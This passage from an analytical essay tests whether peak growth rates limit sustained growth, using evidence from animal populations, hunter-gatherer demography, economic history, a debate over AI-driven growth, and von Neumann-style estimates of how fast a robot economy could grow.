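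Better planning would do less to shorten the time needed to build and equip a factory, which Denain and Rivière put at six to nine months in China under favourable conditions. If factories take six months to build, a manufacturer doubling its output every year needs about 0.4 times its existing capacity under construction. At ten times that speed, output doubles every five weeks, and the manufacturer needs 31 times its existing capacity under construction. Converted car plants and their workers could supply the extra capacity for a while, as they did in the war, but once they were all making robots, growth at that speed would require building factories much faster.

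## Biological populations: fast reproduction and slow long-run growth

American aircraft factories grew during the war by taking in workers and materials from elsewhere, whereas animals, plants and bacteria reproduce, so a population that doubles has twice as many parents for its next doubling. Biologists have measured how fast populations can grow in good conditions, and anthropologists have estimated how fast human numbers grew over many thousands of years. Comparing these rates is a good test of whether a peak rate limits or predicts a sustained one.

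The intrinsic rate of increase, r, is the rate at which a population grows when food, space and predators do not limit it. It equals births minus deaths per individual per year. If N is the number of individuals and nothing limits them,

dN/dt = rN, which gives N(t) = N(0) × e^(rt)

Growth like this can't last long. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, but if one of the fastest-growing species kept doubling every ten minutes, the descendants of a single cell would outweigh the Earth in 22 hours.

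The logistic equation adds a limit in the simplest way:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here K is the carrying capacity, the number of individuals the habitat can support indefinitely. Dividing both sides by N gives a growth rate of r(1 − N/K), which is close to r when the population is tiny and falls linearly to zero as the population approaches K.

Suppose 100 animals arrive in a habitat with room for 10,000, and r is 0.5 per year.

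| Year | Population | Growth rate (per year) | Animals added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.495 | 50 |
| 5 | 1,096 | 0.445 | 488 |
| 10 | 5,999 | 0.200 | 1,200 |
| 15 | 9,481 | 0.026 | 246 |
| 20 | 9,955 | 0.002 | 22 |

The population adds the most animals just after year nine, when the habitat is half full. Someone counting animals would call that the boom, but the per-capita growth rate peaked at the start and has already fallen by half.

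Over 50 years, growth in this example averages ln(10,000/100)/50, or 0.092 per year. If r were 1.0 instead of 0.5, the 50-year average would still be 0.092, because the animals would fill the habitat sooner. Over a long enough period, the average depends on how much room the population had to grow at the start, not on r. The intrinsic rate is therefore a valid upper bound on sustained growth, but it is almost useless for predicting it.

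### Reindeer on St Matthew Island

Logistic growth slows gradually, which would give a forecaster some warning. Real populations can grow at nearly full speed until they collapse.

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea, as emergency food for the crew of a radio station. The crew left without shooting any, and the herd had the island's lichen to itself.

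| Summer | Reindeer | Growth rate since previous count (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | – |
| 1957 | 1,350 | 0.30 |
| 1963 | 6,000 | 0.25 |
| 1966 | 42 | −1.65 |

The herd's growth rate averaged 0.28 per year over the first 19 years, but only 0.017 over the full 22. Only one of the 42 survivors was male, and it probably couldn't breed. The herd later died out.

A logistic curve drawn through the first three counts levels off at about 18,500 reindeer, three times the herd's peak size. It predicts 7,300 reindeer for 1964, but nearly the whole herd had probably died the winter before.

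Biologists disagree about why the herd crashed. David Klein, who made the counts, found in 1963 that the reindeer had stripped most of the lichen and weighed less than in 1957, and concluded that food and climate together controlled their numbers. Miller, Barry and Calvert (2005), in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, blame the weather alone. They calculate about 60 calves per 100 cows in both 1957 and 1963, too many for a starving herd, and argue that a food shortage would have caused a decline over several years. Even the small slowdown in growth after 1957 may not reflect crowding, because the founding herd was mostly young females and could have grown unusually fast for two years and then at a steady 28% a year until the crash.

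They also point to caribou on Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic, whose population fell by 83% in the winter of 1996–97. Their density before the crash was only 0.03 animals per square kilometre, compared with 18 on St Matthew, so a bad winter can wipe out most of a herd even when it has plenty of room.

Klein later reconstructed the winter of 1963–64 with two climatologists. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*, they found record snowfall at the nearest weather station and concluded that deep, crusted snow had kept the animals from food that was already scarce. Both sides accept that the winter killed the reindeer and disagree only about how much crowding contributed. The herd was also living partly off a stock of lichen that takes decades to grow back, much as wartime factories drew on idle workers. Its growth rate would have looked healthy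 for as long as that stock lasted.

Human populations might reach their limits just as suddenly. Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder (2014), in *The Invisible Cliff*, modelled farmers settling an empty habitat. Birth and death rates stayed constant while food was in surplus, sometimes for a long time, and then shortages raised deaths and cut births over a short transition. More land or better yields lengthened the period of surplus, while higher fertility shortened it.

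### The forager population paradox

Many recent hunter-gatherer populations have grown by 1% a year or more. At 1% a year, 100 people would become 7.5 billion in under two thousand years, yet people lived by hunting and gathering for well over a hundred thousand years without coming anywhere near that number. Anthropologists call this the forager population paradox.

Gurven and Davison (2019), in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox*, compared birth and death rates by age in ten small-scale societies, five of them hunter-gatherers. The average hunter-gatherer population grew at 1.1% a year. World population grew from roughly 4 million to 425 million between 7,000 and 500 years ago, or about 0.072% a year, which is about a fifteenth of the hunter-gatherer rate.

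Many people in that period were already farmers, and growth before farming was slower still. There were probably no more than 10 million people 15,000 years ago. Even if the species had started with a single couple 150,000 years ago, growth of about 0.01% a year would have produced that number.

Gurven and Davison asked what could have held long-run growth at zero. With birth rates unchanged, average life expectancy at birth across the ten societies would have had to fall from 35 years to 21, about the level of the shortest-lived society in the sample. In the fastest-growing societies, it would have had to fall below 20, lower than in any human population on record. With death rates unchanged, women who lived through their childbearing years would have had to average 3.8 children instead of 6.0, and few societies without birth control have averaged below four. Ordinary good and bad years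 don't explain zero growth either, because births and deaths in the average hunter-gatherer population would have had to vary about 32 times as much as they differ between the societies in the sample.

Occasional disasters are more promising. A population that grows at rate r and loses a fraction d of its members every T years stays the same size in the long run if

rT = −ln(1 − d)

If a population grows 1% a year, a disaster that kills 30% of it every 36 years is enough to cancel the growth. Gurven and Davison use a more detailed model that tracks people of each age. In their most severe scenario, child mortality rises fivefold and adult mortality twentyfold for a year.

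| Population | Growth rate (per year) | Interval between severe disasters that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Ju/'hoansi (southern Africa) | 0.17% | 110 years |
| Hiwi (Venezuela) | 0.39% | 73 years |
| Agta (Philippines) | 0.50% | 49 years |
| Average hunter-gatherers | 1.12% | 21 years |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 1.38% | 13 years |
| Ache (Paraguay) | 2.64% | 7 years |

The intervals in the bottom rows are implausibly short. Records and living memory among the Hadza and Ache go back about a century and include nothing like a severe disaster every 7 or 13 years. Data on other animals also suggest that disasters are rarer than this. *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul*, a simulation of early settlement in Australia and New Guinea, uses a 14% chance per generation of a disaster that kills about half the population, a rate based on vertebrates in general. With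 28-year generations, such disasters would cancel growth of only about 0.35% a year.

Gurven and Davison therefore favour a combination. If women had five children instead of about six and death rates were 20% higher than in the recent data, the average hunter-gatherer population would need a severe disaster only every 120 years. No part of this explanation is extreme, but there is little direct evidence of how often prehistoric disasters happened.

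In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) argue that part of the paradox comes from how archaeologists measure growth. In the data they compiled, recent hunter-gatherer populations grew by 0.26% to 2% a year. The archaeological estimates range from roughly zero to 0.3%, and those covering several thousand years are mostly near 0.04%. Archaeologists get these figures by counting radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, assuming that more people leave more remains.

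To test the method, Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years, growing by 0.4% to 3% a year in the booms. They drew 5,000 dates from its history, added realistic dating errors and reconstructed the population as an archaeologist would. The reconstruction lost the booms and crashes and showed growth of 0.1% a year, close to the 0.07% a year by which they had raised the environment's productivity. The long-run rate therefore mostly reflected how fast the carrying capacity had risen.

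Tax records suggest that real hunter-gatherers also had booms and crashes. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, the Sámi of northern Norway and Finland still lived largely by hunting and gathering, and their numbers grew by 1% to 3% a year in good periods. Such early growth makes it harder to attribute the fast growth of recent groups to modern medicine or the end of warfare. Wars between Sweden and Russia caused one of the crashes. Another, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth, and people complained of hunger and scarce game. But the records count taxpayers, so some of the swings could reflect people moving or avoiding tax.

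The two explanations are partly compatible. Gurven and Davison's model has no carrying capacity and doesn't specify what causes the disasters. Tallavaara and Jørgensen think food supply sets the level around which a population rises and falls, in which case some disasters would be a consequence of growth. Under both explanations, populations with enough food normally grow fast, but sustained growth is rare.

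The recent growth rates would have worked as a ceiling on prehistoric growth but would have been a very poor basis for forecasting it. Long-run rates in semiconductors were half to two-thirds of the burst rates, and applying the lower ratio to 1.1% would have predicted growth of 0.55% a year. Over 10,000 years, that rate multiplies a population by about 10²⁴, while a rate of 0.01% a year multiplies it by 2.7.

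Knowing which group grew fastest would not have helped forecast long-run growth either. The Ache grew 15 times as fast as the Ju/'hoansi in the twentieth century, but neither group's ancestors can have averaged much above zero for long. A forecaster would have done better to start from the carrying capacity and ask what could raise it, as farming did in many regions. *A model of long-term population growth with an application to Central West Argentina* describes how population growth rose when people took up farming, and how births and deaths then moved back towards balance over a few centuries.

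### How fast organisms can double

Small organisms in good conditions grow at rates far beyond anything in the records of firms or factories.

| Organism | Doubling time | Growth rate (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* (a marine bacterium) | 10 minutes | 36,000 |
| Fastest green algae | 2 hours | 3,000 |
| Fruit flies | 1.2 days | 210 |
| Fastest duckweed (a floating plant) | 1.3 days | 190 |
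| Rats | 6 weeks | 6.0 |
| Reindeer on St Matthew Island | 2.5 years | 0.28 |
| Average recent hunter-gatherers | 62 years | 0.011 |

The rat figure and the fruit fly rate in the table both come from Forethought. The fruit fly rate is a rough calculation that assumes every egg survives and food never runs short. At 29°C, an egg becomes an adult in seven days and a female can then lay 100 eggs a day, so one pair could become 202 flies in about eight days.

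The maximum population growth rate falls as organisms get bigger. Within each of three groups (single-celled organisms, cold-blooded animals and warm-blooded animals), it is roughly proportional to body mass to the power −0.27, though the level differs between groups. A species ten times heavier than another in its group therefore takes nearly twice as long to double its numbers, and one 10,000 times heavier takes about 12 times as long. Larger animals use less energy per gram of body mass and take longer to mature.

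Physics may not be the whole explanation. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* (2022) measured how fast individual organisms gain mass, which differs from population growth because young animals gain weight much faster than a population can multiply. The measured scaling exponents did not match the predictions of theories based on energy use. The study suggests that natural selection also works less efficiently in larger organisms, which usually have smaller populations, so mutations that slightly slow growth are more likely to persist. If that is right, large organisms grow more slowly than they physically could, and an engineer might be able to do better.

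### Is biology a ceiling for machines?

Forethought uses these doubling times to estimate how fast an industrial explosion could eventually become. Bacteria seem too simple to compare with machines that must build other machines capable of producing everything in a modern economy, so Forethought uses animals with brains instead, with fruit flies as the fast case and rats as the cautious one. It concludes that doubling in days or weeks is an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply.

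In the discussion of Forethought's essay, one commenter objected that biological growth rates show what speeds are possible but don't limit how fast a designed machine could grow. There is no reason to expect evolution to have found the fastest possible doubling time, just as a cheetah's speed doesn't limit a car's. If fruit flies can double in about a day, the shortest possible doubling time is about a day or less.

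One of the essay's authors agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term, but did not accept that the figure was a lower bound on speed either. Engineers might outdo evolution, but a fruit fly can't build a steel mill, and fast reproduction is only useful here if the offspring can do the other work an economy needs. Nobody knows how to give a fly arbitrary instructions either, as a programmer can with a computer. The author ended up treating days or weeks as an estimate that could be wrong in either direction. That seems right, because fruit flies can double in a day, but nobody has yet shown that anything able to run an economy can double that fast.

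Another commenter proposed getting around the limit on body size by growing a population of small organisms first. A thousand engineered "flies" of one milligram each would double in number every two days. After 50 doublings, or about 100 days, they would weigh as much as ten billion robots of 100 kilograms each, and would then merge into large biological robots through something like metamorphosis. The essay's author replied that metamorphosis rearranges a single animal and is not known to combine millions of them, and that larger, more sophisticated organisms consistently take longer to reproduce.

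Food would be a problem even if the merging worked. The last doubling would add half a billion tonnes of flies in two days. If the flies were 70% water and wasted no food, they would need 150 million tonnes of dry food, about nine times the world's grain output over those two days. They could eat forests instead, but the forests would eventually run out.

Another commenter raised a more general weakness in the comparison, which is that flies, rats and most bacteria eat organic matter that other organisms have already made. A fly gets its amino acids from rotting fruit, whereas a robot factory has to make motors and circuit boards starting from ore.

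Duckweed shows that fast doubling doesn't require ready-made food. It builds itself from sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, and can still double in under two days. But duckweed has no trunk or branches to maintain, and its raw materials are already dispersed in air and water. Making machines from steel, copper and silicon requires mining, crushing and purifying raw materials, and the energy this takes could slow the machines' replication considerably. Machines made mostly of carbon, as plants are, might avoid much of this energy use, but nobody knows how to build an industrial economy out of them.

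Forethought also estimates the maximum speed by extrapolating experience curves. It starts with robots that double in a year and assumes that their doubling time falls tenfold each time production grows by a certain factor, which ranges from 10 on the fastest assumption to 100,000 on the cautious one. It estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ robots, a billion times the number of humanoids made by 2025. After that much growth, the doubling time would be a few days on the cautious assumption, a few hours on the middle one and less than a second on the fastest. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so the experience curve must flatten at some point, but the calculation doesn't show where.

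The estimate of how many robots the Earth could power may be more useful to a forecaster than the estimate of how fast they could multiply. If the Earth could power a billion times the initial number, the population could double about 30 times. Robots that doubled every week would reach that limit in seven months, and robots that doubled every day would reach it in one month. In both cases, their growth rate over ten years would average at most ln(10⁹)/10, or 2.1 per year, unless they expanded beyond Earth or each used much less power.

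## Whole economies: when a new era overtakes old records

People have greatly raised the limits on their own numbers and output, first with farming and then with industry, which a herd of reindeer on an island can't do. These changes are the hardest test of the claim that peak short-run growth rates cap sustained long-run rates. Someone in 1700 could have looked up the fastest economic growth on record and assumed that no sustained rate in the next three centuries would exceed it.

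Historians have since reconstructed yearly output for a few countries as far back as the thirteenth century, so we can check how well that forecast would have done. Broadberry and Wallis (2017), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance*, average the data over periods of roughly fifty years. In the table below, a "good year" is one in which output per person rose. The first column gives the highest average growth in good years for any period before 1700.

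| Country | Average good year, best period before 1700 | Best half-century before 1700 | Average of all years, 1950–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 9.3% (1550–1600) | 1.07% (1650–1700) | 2.1% |
| Netherlands | 11.9% (1600–1650) | 0.78% (1550–1600) | 2.4% |
| Italy | 7.8% (1400–1450) | 0.28% (1348–1400) | 3.0% |
| Spain | 5.4% (1650–1700) | 0.34% (1650–1700) | 3.8% |

In all four countries, the modern sustained growth rate was lower than growth in even an average good year in the earlier era, so a ceiling based on single years would have held. But the modern rate exceeded a ceiling based on half-centuries in all four, by a factor of two in Britain and about eleven in Italy and Spain.

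The yearly peaks are also the least reliable numbers in the table. *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance* (Broadberry and Wallis, 2025) uses revised British data for 1700–1750. The revision lowered average growth in good years from 4.76% to 2.85%, but the average for all years only from 0.23% to 0.15%. Measurement error would produce this pattern, because it inflates the best years and mostly cancels out over fifty years. The single-year ceiling may have held partly because the old data exaggerate how much output varied from year to year.

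### Best years, decades and centuries

The British estimates from 2017 allow a rough comparison of different windows.

| Window | Best before 1700, output per person | Best before 1700, total output | Did later sustained growth exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | Above 9.3% | Above 8.6% | No |
| Decade | Roughly 2% to 5% | Roughly 2% to 5% | Unclear |
| Half-century | 1.07% | 1.02% | Yes |
| Century | 0.38% | 0.62% | Yes |

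The decade figures are only estimates from the formula for expected peaks. Yearly growth before 1700 had a standard deviation of perhaps 7%. If each year's growth was independent of the last, the best of 43 decades would average about 5%. But a good harvest raises output one year, and an ordinary harvest lowers it again the next. If all the variation was of that kind, the best decade would average a little under 2%. Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, finds that income per head in Britain and the Netherlands before 1750 grew only in a few decades, followed by long stagnation. If all of Britain's growth between 1650 and 1700 came in two decades, output per person grew 2.7% a year in those decades, faster than it has since 1950.

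The length of the forecast matters as much as the window. From 1700 to 2008, British output per person grew by an average of about 0.9% a year, less than the 1.07% of the best half-century before 1700. A forecaster who used that earlier rate as a ceiling would have been right about the three-century average but wrong about the last half-century, when growth was twice as fast.

Total output broke its half-century record earlier than output per person did. It grew 1.20% a year from 1750 to 1800, while the population grew quickly and output per person grew only 0.43% a year. Output per person broke its own record either in the mid-nineteenth century or only after 1950, depending on which estimates are used. It grew 0.79% a year from 1800 to 1870 in the British series, but 1.50% a year from 1820 to 1870 in the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for the United Kingdom.

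A forecaster who looked at other countries would have found a higher past growth rate to use as a ceiling for total output. Holland's economy grew 1.92% a year from 1540 to 1620. Britain's grew only slightly faster, at 2.07% a year, from 1800 to 1870. But according to Open Philanthropy, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a growth rate nearly twice Holland's.

### Fewer bad years

Long-run growth improved mainly because economies shrank less often and less deeply. Broadberry and Wallis split average growth into the contributions of good and bad years:

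g = f₊ × g₊ + f₋ × g₋

Here f₊ is the share of years in which output per person rose, and g₊ is average growth in those years. The terms f₋ and g₋ are the corresponding share and average growth rate for years in which it fell. They apply this to 18 countries in Europe, North America and Australasia.

| Period | Share of years with growth | Growth in good years | Growth in bad years | Average of all years |
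|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 66% | 3.88% | −3.04% | 1.40% |
| 1870–1910 | 67% | 3.16% | −2.30% | 1.31% |
| 1910–1950 | 65% | 5.20% | −6.10% | 1.23% |
| 1950–2008 | 88% | 3.06% | −1.23% | 2.55% |

Average growth rose by 1.15 percentage points between the first period and the last. Broadberry and Wallis attribute 79% of that rise to less shrinking and 21% to a larger contribution from years of growth. That contribution increased only because years of growth became more common, since the growth rate within them fell.

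The size of bursts did not help predict sustained growth here. Growth in good years was fastest from 1910 to 1950, the period with the lowest average growth. Similarly, across countries from 1950 to 2011, those with incomes of $5,000 to $10,000 per person grew 5.15% in good years and those above $20,000 grew 3.85%, yet both groups averaged slightly under 3% over the whole period.

The split doesn't show that avoiding recessions caused the improvement. Suppose an economy alternates between growth of 5% and −3%, averaging 1%. If its underlying trend rises to 2% and its swings get smaller, it might alternate between 3% and 1%. Growth in good years has fallen and the economy no longer shrinks, so the formula attributes the whole gain to less shrinking, even though the trend has doubled.

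Broadberry and Wallis argue that faster technical progress was too small to explain the change. They cite estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, in which British productivity growth, after allowing for capital, labour and education, rose only from 0.05% a year in 1760–1780 to 0.35% in 1831–1873. The decline of farming, with its unpredictable harvests, doesn't explain much either. Giving the medieval British economy the smaller farm sector of 1841 would have raised its growth only from 0.16% to 0.18% a year. They think political stability and better institutions mattered more, which is plausible but harder to measure.

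Rich countries now have little left to gain from avoiding bad years. After 1950, bad years reduced average growth in the 18 countries by only 0.16 percentage points a year, so eliminating them would have raised the average from 2.55% to about 2.7%. Growth of 10% or 20% a year would require much faster growth in good years, which did not happen during the last improvement.

### Hanson's growth eras

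The economist Robin Hanson describes economic history as a sequence of eras, each with its own steady growth rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits a sum of exponential curves to estimates of world output since two million BC. Each curve starts as a tiny part of the total and eventually outgrows the one before it.

| Era | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Growth rate (per year) | Doublings of world output |
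|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 230,000 years | 0.000003 | 8.7 |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 0.0008 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed transition | 1730 | 58 years | 0.012 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years | 0.046 | 6.3 by 2000 |

Sustained growth in the farming era was about 270 times as fast as in the hunting era, and growth in the industrial era was nearly 60 times as fast as in the farming era. Both times, the earlier era's sustained rate was far too low to serve as a ceiling for the later one. Short-run peaks would have worked better as ceilings, at least for the change from hunting to farming. Recent forager populations with enough food have grown by about 1% a year, more than ten times the sustained rate of the farming era.

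Hanson's account suggests that a forecaster might find the next sustained growth rate in a part of the economy that is already growing much faster than the whole. There is always some such part, but it almost always slows down as it gets bigger. Very rarely, it keeps its pace and the whole economy's growth rate rises to match. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Someone in 1750 who extrapolated from journals would have had the right growth rate for the twentieth-century economy. But Hanson chose journals with hindsight, and a forecaster at the time would have had to choose them from among many other fast-growing things.

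Hanson prefers a second version of the model, in which the old and new economies can help each other grow, so one era gives way to the next gradually. This version puts the doubling time of the industrial era at 6.3 years, a pace the world hasn't reached yet because the transition is still under way.

Hanson tested both versions on data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and the gradual version predicted 22-fold growth. Output grew 37-fold. The gradual version then overestimated growth from 2000 to 2019. Its growth rate is a weighted average of the farming and industrial rates, with equal weights in 2020, so it implies growth of about 0.052 per year over that period. That would have multiplied output by 2.7, but output only doubled.

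If another era begins and the speed-up resembles earlier ones, the gradual version implies the world economy would double every one to two weeks. The simple sum gives a doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson argues for a speed-up of 60- to 250-fold and a doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by that speed-up gives three weeks to three months, and the shorter figures follow only from the 6.3-year doubling time.

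### Two transitions and very poor data

Output has moved from one era of growth to another only twice, which is too few cases to predict the size of a third change with much confidence. If we treat the two speed-ups in the gradual version, roughly 250-fold and 145-fold, as draws from the same lognormal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for the next one runs from a slowdown to a speed-up of tens of thousands of times. Hanson gets a third case by counting the growth of animal brains before humans as an era, which narrows the interval to about 40- to 750-fold. But he concedes that brain size isn't directly comparable with output, so most of the apparent precision comes from the least relevant case. Both intervals also assume that there will be another transition.

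The early data are weak too. The economist Bradford DeLong, whose series Hanson uses, derived ancient output from population estimates. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson relies on just two population estimates, for two million BC and about 750,000 BC. Those two estimates can't show whether growth in the hunting era was steady or came in bursts and collapses.

Other researchers read the same history as one long acceleration, in which a bigger economy always grows faster. Open Philanthropy modeled world output since 10,000 BC this way. The simplest curve of this type fits Hanson's data much worse than a sequence of eras does, and it reaches infinite output in 2004. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also notes that growth over the last half-century has fallen well behind the long-run trend.

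*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* finds very little evidence for a long acceleration in growth. It calls most of the premodern data "extremely unreliable" and argues that a single speed-up around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well. In the discussion of the paper, the researcher who built Open Philanthropy's model defended using explicit statistical models, but conceded that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics might offer no more insight than verbal argument.

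All sides of this dispute accept that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, and one such rise is enough to refute the ceiling claim for long windows. So the dispute matters very little for the forecaster in 1700, though it matters a great deal for predicting another speed-up.

### How well one decade predicts the next

Within the modern era, a country's recent growth is a poor guide to its future growth. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared growth in output per person in successive decades for up to 142 countries. The correlation between one decade and the next ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. After a gap of two decades, it was 0.15 in one comparison and about zero in the other.

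A country typically keeps about 30% of its growth lead over the world average in the next decade. If the world average is 2% and a country has been growing at 8%, the best guess for its next decade is 2 + 0.3 × 6, or 3.8%. Booms last longer than slumps, and countries with above-average growth kept about 44% of their lead, which would raise the guess to 4.6%.

Pritchett and Summers also list 28 episodes since 1950 in which output per person grew by more than 6% a year for at least eight years. The median episode lasted nine years. Of the 21 that had ended, 19 gave way to slower growth, and median growth afterwards was 2.1%, close to the world average. The speed of the boom made no visible difference to later growth, which averaged 2.2% a year after the ten fastest episodes and 2.4% after the other eleven.

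The list is a better guide to typical booms than to the maximum growth rate. Its fastest entry is Trinidad and Tobago, at 9.8% a year from 2002 to 2010, but it omits Equatorial Guinea, which Pritchett and Summers drop from their growth comparisons as "frequently a massive outlier". Leaving out a tiny oil producer is sensible when estimating a correlation, but a forecaster looking for a ceiling needs the outliers.

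### Catch-up growth

China has had the longest run of very fast growth. Its output per person grew 7.6% a year from 1977 to 1991 and 8.6% a year from 1991 to 2010, including close to 10% a year over the last ten years of that period. Total output grew even faster because the population was rising. Taiwan grew 6.8% a year for 32 years, and South Korea grew more than 6% a year for 29. Japan grew 9.0% a year from 1959 to 1970, then slowed to 3.4%.

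China's growth averaged about 8.2% a year over 33 years, well above the 5.2% that the 18 richer countries averaged in their good years between 1910 and 1950, but below American growth in the fastest years of the Second World War. As in Britain after 1700, later growth broke the records for longer periods but not the record for a single year.

These countries could grow so fast because they started far behind. They could import machines, copy production methods and move farm workers into factories with proven designs, while a country at the technological frontier has to invent new methods before it can use them. Catch-up growth also ends once the gap closes. A country that starts with a tenth of the frontier's income and grows at 0.08 per year while the frontier grows at 0.02 closes the gap in ln(10)/0.06, or about 38 years, though most booms end long before that.

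Growth at the frontier is much slower and steadier. Pritchett and Summers cite Denmark, where output per person grew 1.9% a year between 1890 and 1916. Extending that rate to 2010 predicts output per person to within about 1% of the actual figure. They warn against reading much into this, because Denmark was already growing near the average, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave the same answer. The claim that leading countries grow steadily is also partly circular, since a country that stops growing stops being a leader. Argentina, for example, was about as rich as France and Germany in 1890.

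### What the accelerations imply about AI

Clancy and Besiroglu agree on most of this history but draw different conclusions from it about whether AI that can do most human work would raise growth in output per person to about 20% a year. That would be twice the pace of the fastest boom on Pritchett and Summers' list.

Besiroglu thinks past accelerations make this fairly unsurprising, because the same mechanism could produce another one. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, it can roughly double its output by copying what it already does. But the extra workers also come up with new ideas, which everyone can use at once, so output more than doubles. For most of history, higher output then fed a larger population, which produced still more ideas. In rich countries this loop broke when population growth stopped rising with income. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*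 (Davidson, 2021) gives the same explanation for why growth sped up over 10,000 years but has been constant at the frontier for the last 150. AI workers could restore the loop, Besiroglu argues, because companies can build more of them whenever they have the money. Electricity and computers couldn't restore it because they replaced people in only some tasks.

Clancy accepts that growth has accelerated before and has occasionally reached double digits, but points out that economists don't usually attribute any of those cases to a sudden influx of intelligence. Clancy considers the automation of the past century the closest precedent. Machines took over the work of dockers, assembly-line workers and human calculators, which freed people for other jobs, and rising wages gave companies more reason to automate. Growth at the frontier still stayed at about 2%. Clancy expects AI to raise that rate,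 but also expects "a billion little bottlenecks", such as clinical trials, planning permission, crops that take months to grow and customers who prefer to deal with a person. The output of industries that AI does transform may become so cheap that it hardly counts in GDP.

Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and often required expensive changes elsewhere, while a general AI system could take over many tasks at once. He adds that companies could avoid some delays by running hundreds of experiments in parallel. Clancy considers these replies speculative and distrusts economic models applied so far outside the conditions they were built to explain.

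East Asia's record only partly supports Besiroglu. It shows that a society can build factories and retrain workers fast enough to grow by 8% or more for decades, which counts against the idea that such growth is physically or socially impossible. But those countries were adopting methods that others had already developed, which the world as a whole cannot do. AI would have to supply new methods as quickly as China could copy existing ones, and later considerably faster.

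Clancy also notes that the computing power used to train AI systems grew about 100-million-fold in the decade to 2023 without any visible effect on economic growth. Rapid growth in an input therefore does not guarantee rapid growth in output. This is weaker evidence about the AI in their question, since the systems of 2023 could do only a small share of human work.

At the end of the debate, Clancy proposed that they meet again when output per person has tripled, which would take 55 years at 2% annual growth or six years at 20%.

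## Calculating a ceiling from how production works

A forecaster can also estimate a ceiling without using growth records, by calculating how long an economy's machines would take to build a second set of machines like themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do this. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output.

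### An economy with two products

Suppose an economy contains only machines and power stations. Each machine uses all the electricity from one power station and makes two units of equipment a year. A new machine takes one unit of equipment and a new power station takes three. If there are M machines and M power stations, the economy makes 2M units a year, and expanding both stocks at rate g uses (1 + 3)gM units. Therefore

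2M = 4gM, which gives g = 0.5 per year

The economy doubles every 1.4 years, and it cannot sustain anything faster without better methods.

Payback time, the time a piece of capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, gives a quicker but looser answer. A machine can build another machine in half a year, so the number of machines can't keep growing at a rate faster than 1/0.5, or 2 per year. Building a power station takes one machine, running on the output of one power station, a year and a half, so the number of power stations can't keep growing at a rate faster than 1/1.5, or 0.67 per year. Both limits are correct, but the economy has to build machines and power stations together, so its true ceiling is lower than either.

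The ceiling limits sustained growth but allows short bursts above it. If the economy starts with one machine and four power stations, it can put all its output into machines, and the number of machines then grows at a rate of 2 per year for about eight months. By then there are four machines, no power stations are idle, and the growth rate falls to 0.5 per year. The peak rate was four times the sustained rate because the economy began with spare power stations.

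### Today's methods without human workers

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made this calculation for the American economy in *The AI industrial explosion*. The main data are the government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder added data on the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out. If x is a list of every industry's output, the growth rate g satisfies

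x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here Ax is the output that industries use up as materials and services, Dx is the output that replaces worn-out capital, and Bx is the capital needed to produce x. In this equation, no output goes to consumers.

The first of the series' four essays assumes that robots and computers can do all the work, but that every industry otherwise keeps its current methods. A steel mill, for example, needs as much ore, electricity and equipment per tonne as it does now. In May 2026 Binder revised the assumptions about robots and computing, which lowered the growth rates moderately. The table gives the revised annual rates, and each row adds one complication to the row above.

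| Assumption | Current operating hours | Around the clock, with maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Equipment and buildings take time to deliver | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

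Binder expects a robot economy's operating hours to fall between the last two columns. Such an economy would double every 9 to 14 months, with delivery times included and nothing consumed. American GDP grew at 0.17 per year in its fastest wartime year, so a ceiling based on that record would be far too low for a robot economy.

Longer operating hours matter more here than they did in the war, when lengthening the working week at aircraft plants gave a one-time increase in output. If machines use the extra hours to make more machines, the growth rate rises and stays higher.

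The result does not seem unique to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries and excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data gave implausibly high rates. Rates in the other 16 ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and averaged 0.54.

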